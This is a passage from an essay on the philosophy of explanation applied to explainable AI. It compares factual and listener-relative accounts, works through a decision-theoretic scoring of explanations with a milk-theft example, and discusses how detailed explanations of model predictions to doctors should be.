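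So the five places work better for checking an explanation than for planning a conversation. The joint-construction view is right about planning, at least when the recipient can respond. But the applicant who receives a letter about her phone contract may have no chance to respond, and in that case someone has to decide in advance what the letter should explain.

### Does an explanation need a listener?

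Nyrup and Robinson's definition makes no sense without an audience. An older tradition in philosophy treats explanation as a relation between facts that holds whoever is listening. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, take Robert Nozick's version as typical. Nozick (1983) stipulates a relation "correctly explains" with three properties:

- nothing explains itself;
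- if X explains Y, then Y doesn't explain X;
- if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z.

The relation covers all explanations, including those that nobody knows.

Besold and Uckelman object that Nozick gives no argument for this and never specifies what kind of thing X and Y are. They also doubt the three properties. They suggest that a brute fact would be its own explanation, but people usually call a fact brute because it has no explanation. Their better example comes from mathematics, where one can prove Zorn's lemma and the axiom of choice from each other. They think which one explains the other depends partly on which one a person learned first. A defender of Nozick could answer that this only shows what the person can derive from what she already knows, since not every proof is an explanation.

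Their objection that Nozick's account can't separate explanations from other reasons is harder to answer. Suppose somebody asks why a car is red. It may be true that it reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, and that the dealer had no other colours. The first answer suits a physics class, the second suits police officers who were looking for a blue car with that number plate, and the third suits friends who know that the owner usually prefers other colours.

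Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is at least approximately true, is relevant to the purpose of the question, and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. A bank that tells a customer that the algorithm produced a "no" may have given her a reason, but, like a parent who says "Because I said so", it has explained very little.

The best defence of the factual view accepts that listeners need different things. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* quotes the philosopher Michael Strevens, who compares the conventions of communication to atmospheric distortion, which an astronomer studies to see the stars more clearly. Similarly, the physics class and the police need different facts about the car, but their needs don't create those facts or make one fact cause another.

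The same paper discusses an example from Wesley Salmon that supports this. A man takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not that he couldn't have become pregnant anyway, will find the outcome less surprising once she hears that he took them. Yet the pills don't explain the outcome, because they played no part in it. An account of explanation based only on the listener's state of mind can't rule them out.

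Besold and Uckelman could accept much of this defence, since they agree that reasons and causes need no listener. The remaining disagreement is partly about the two senses of "explanation" that also mattered for GPT-5.2's answer. Nyrup and Robinson point out that people say both that a cold explains a sore throat and that a doctor explains how a vaccine works.

The choice of words still matters when nobody has found the reason. Suppose the doctor never thinks of sedation, and the patient later wakes up. On the factual view, the wrong prediction has an explanation that the hospital has missed. By Nyrup and Robinson's definition, the prediction isn't yet explainable to anyone at the hospital, because nobody there can supply the information. An investigator will find the factual way of speaking more natural, since she is looking for something she can't yet tell anybody.

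### Putting the recipient's beliefs into the formula

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* combines the two views. It treats "because X" as a claim about causes that is true or false regardless of who hears it. The listener's beliefs and goals determine which true claim is best. The paper applies this to the philosopher N. R. Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A physician cites the victim's bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Each names the part of the same causal story that his or her listeners can use.

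The listener starts with a probability for each situation he considers possible, and he has a choice to make. An explanation *m* changes his probabilities, which may change his choice. The score of the explanation is

Goodness(*m*) = (his expected reward after hearing *m*) − (his expected reward without it),

where both rewards are for the situation he is really in.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both of them took it, and he wants to confront whoever did. He asks Alice, who knows that it was both. The paper assigns these rewards:

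| Bob confronts | Only Charlie took it | Only Dana took it | Both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Bob thinks the three situations are equally likely, always picks the action with the highest expected reward, and tosses a coin if two actions tie. If Alice names both culprits, he confronts both and gets a reward of 1. If she says only "Charlie took it" and he takes her literally, he can't tell whether Dana helped. Confronting Charlie alone and confronting both then have the same expected reward, so he tosses the coin and gets 0.5 on average. Alice should therefore give the fuller answer unless the extra effort of saying and understanding it outweighs the average gain of 0.5.

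The formula also gives the full answer a score of 0, which is odd because Bob has learned who took his milk. Without any explanation, Bob would have confronted both, because that has an expected reward of 1/3 and the other two actions have 0. Confronting both happens to be right, so the full answer doesn't increase his reward and scores 1 − 1 = 0. The paper stresses that a listener's goals can be very abstract. If Bob instead wanted to bet on who took the milk, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, the full answer would score 2/3. How good an explanation is can therefore depend heavily on which goal one attributes to the listener.

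In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a definition of a good explanation must also take into account the other person's prior belief in each fact that one could offer. Suppose the model would have predicted recovery for the doctor's patient if the connection had been stronger, and also if the injury had been more recent. If the doctor knows the date of the injury but hasn't seen the scan, the connection is probably the better fact to mention.

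An explainer can tell someone something new by mentioning a cause they already know, as an example in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* shows. Bob arrives late, finds Charlie cross, and wonders whether Charlie also minds that he forgot their birthday. Alice has time to give only one reason, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't, because Alice would have mentioned it. This is a counterexample to a 2005 definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which roughly required explainers to leave out what the recipient already knows. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* describes that definition as relative to what a person believes about causes.

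When software names one weak connection, a doctor may reason in the same way and conclude that nothing else in the scan mattered. This is risky because the paper assumes that the speaker knows all the relevant facts and wants only to be useful, and software may not meet either condition.

Like the pattern in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, these proposals depend on how well the explainer knows the recipient's beliefs. Mahon and colleagues use their definition to explore why good explanations of a language model's outputs are hard to produce. A chatbot that talks to millions of strangers usually has little evidence of what each of them believes.

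### Is resolution a separate place?

If beliefs, goals and costs determine which explanation is best, they also determine how detailed it should be. Alice settles the level of detail by comparing the possible answers and choosing the best one, rather than by choosing a level first.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* treats Yablo's pigeon example this way. Bob wants to buy targets that the pigeon will peck at. "Because it was red" is more useful to him than "because it was scarlet", since he learns from it that crimson targets will work too. If the shop sold only scarlet targets, the two answers would be equally useful. On this account, resolution seems to follow from the other places, and the five-place sentence could omit it.

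But the calculation also needs the listener's goal and the effort each possible answer requires, which the other four places don't contain. These may not all be facts about R, because the purpose of the explanation may belong to somebody else, like the health official who wants doctors to catch mistakes. The calculation can also end in a tie, as it does when the shop sells only scarlet targets, and then something else has to settle the level of detail.

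The vocabulary is a bigger problem, because the paper assumes that everything the listener considers possible involves the same fixed list of variables, such as whether Charlie took the milk and whether Dana did. It acknowledges that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener didn't know about, but leaves this to future work. The doctor's case depends on such a variable. Software can describe a brain scan by the signal at thousands of separate points, by the strength of the connections between regions, or by one figure for the whole brain. The formula can pick the most useful message about connections only if connections are already on the list, so whoever drew up the list has already decided how detailed the answer can be.

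The factual view doesn't fill this gap. If explanation is a relation between facts, the signals at thousands of points and the weak connection may both explain the prediction, and the relation alone doesn't determine which to tell the doctor. A defender could add a rule that ignores the listener, such as Buijsman's preference for abstract explanations, but that rule didn't single out one level for the Dallas answer either.

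Resolution therefore depends on the other places but is not redundant. When the vocabulary is fixed and the goal is known, an explainer can often work out the resolution last. In conversation, people tend to specify the resolution before the goal. When the doctor asks which connection was weak, she requests a finer answer before anyone has worked out what she wants to do with it, and her request may be the explainer's best evidence of her goal.
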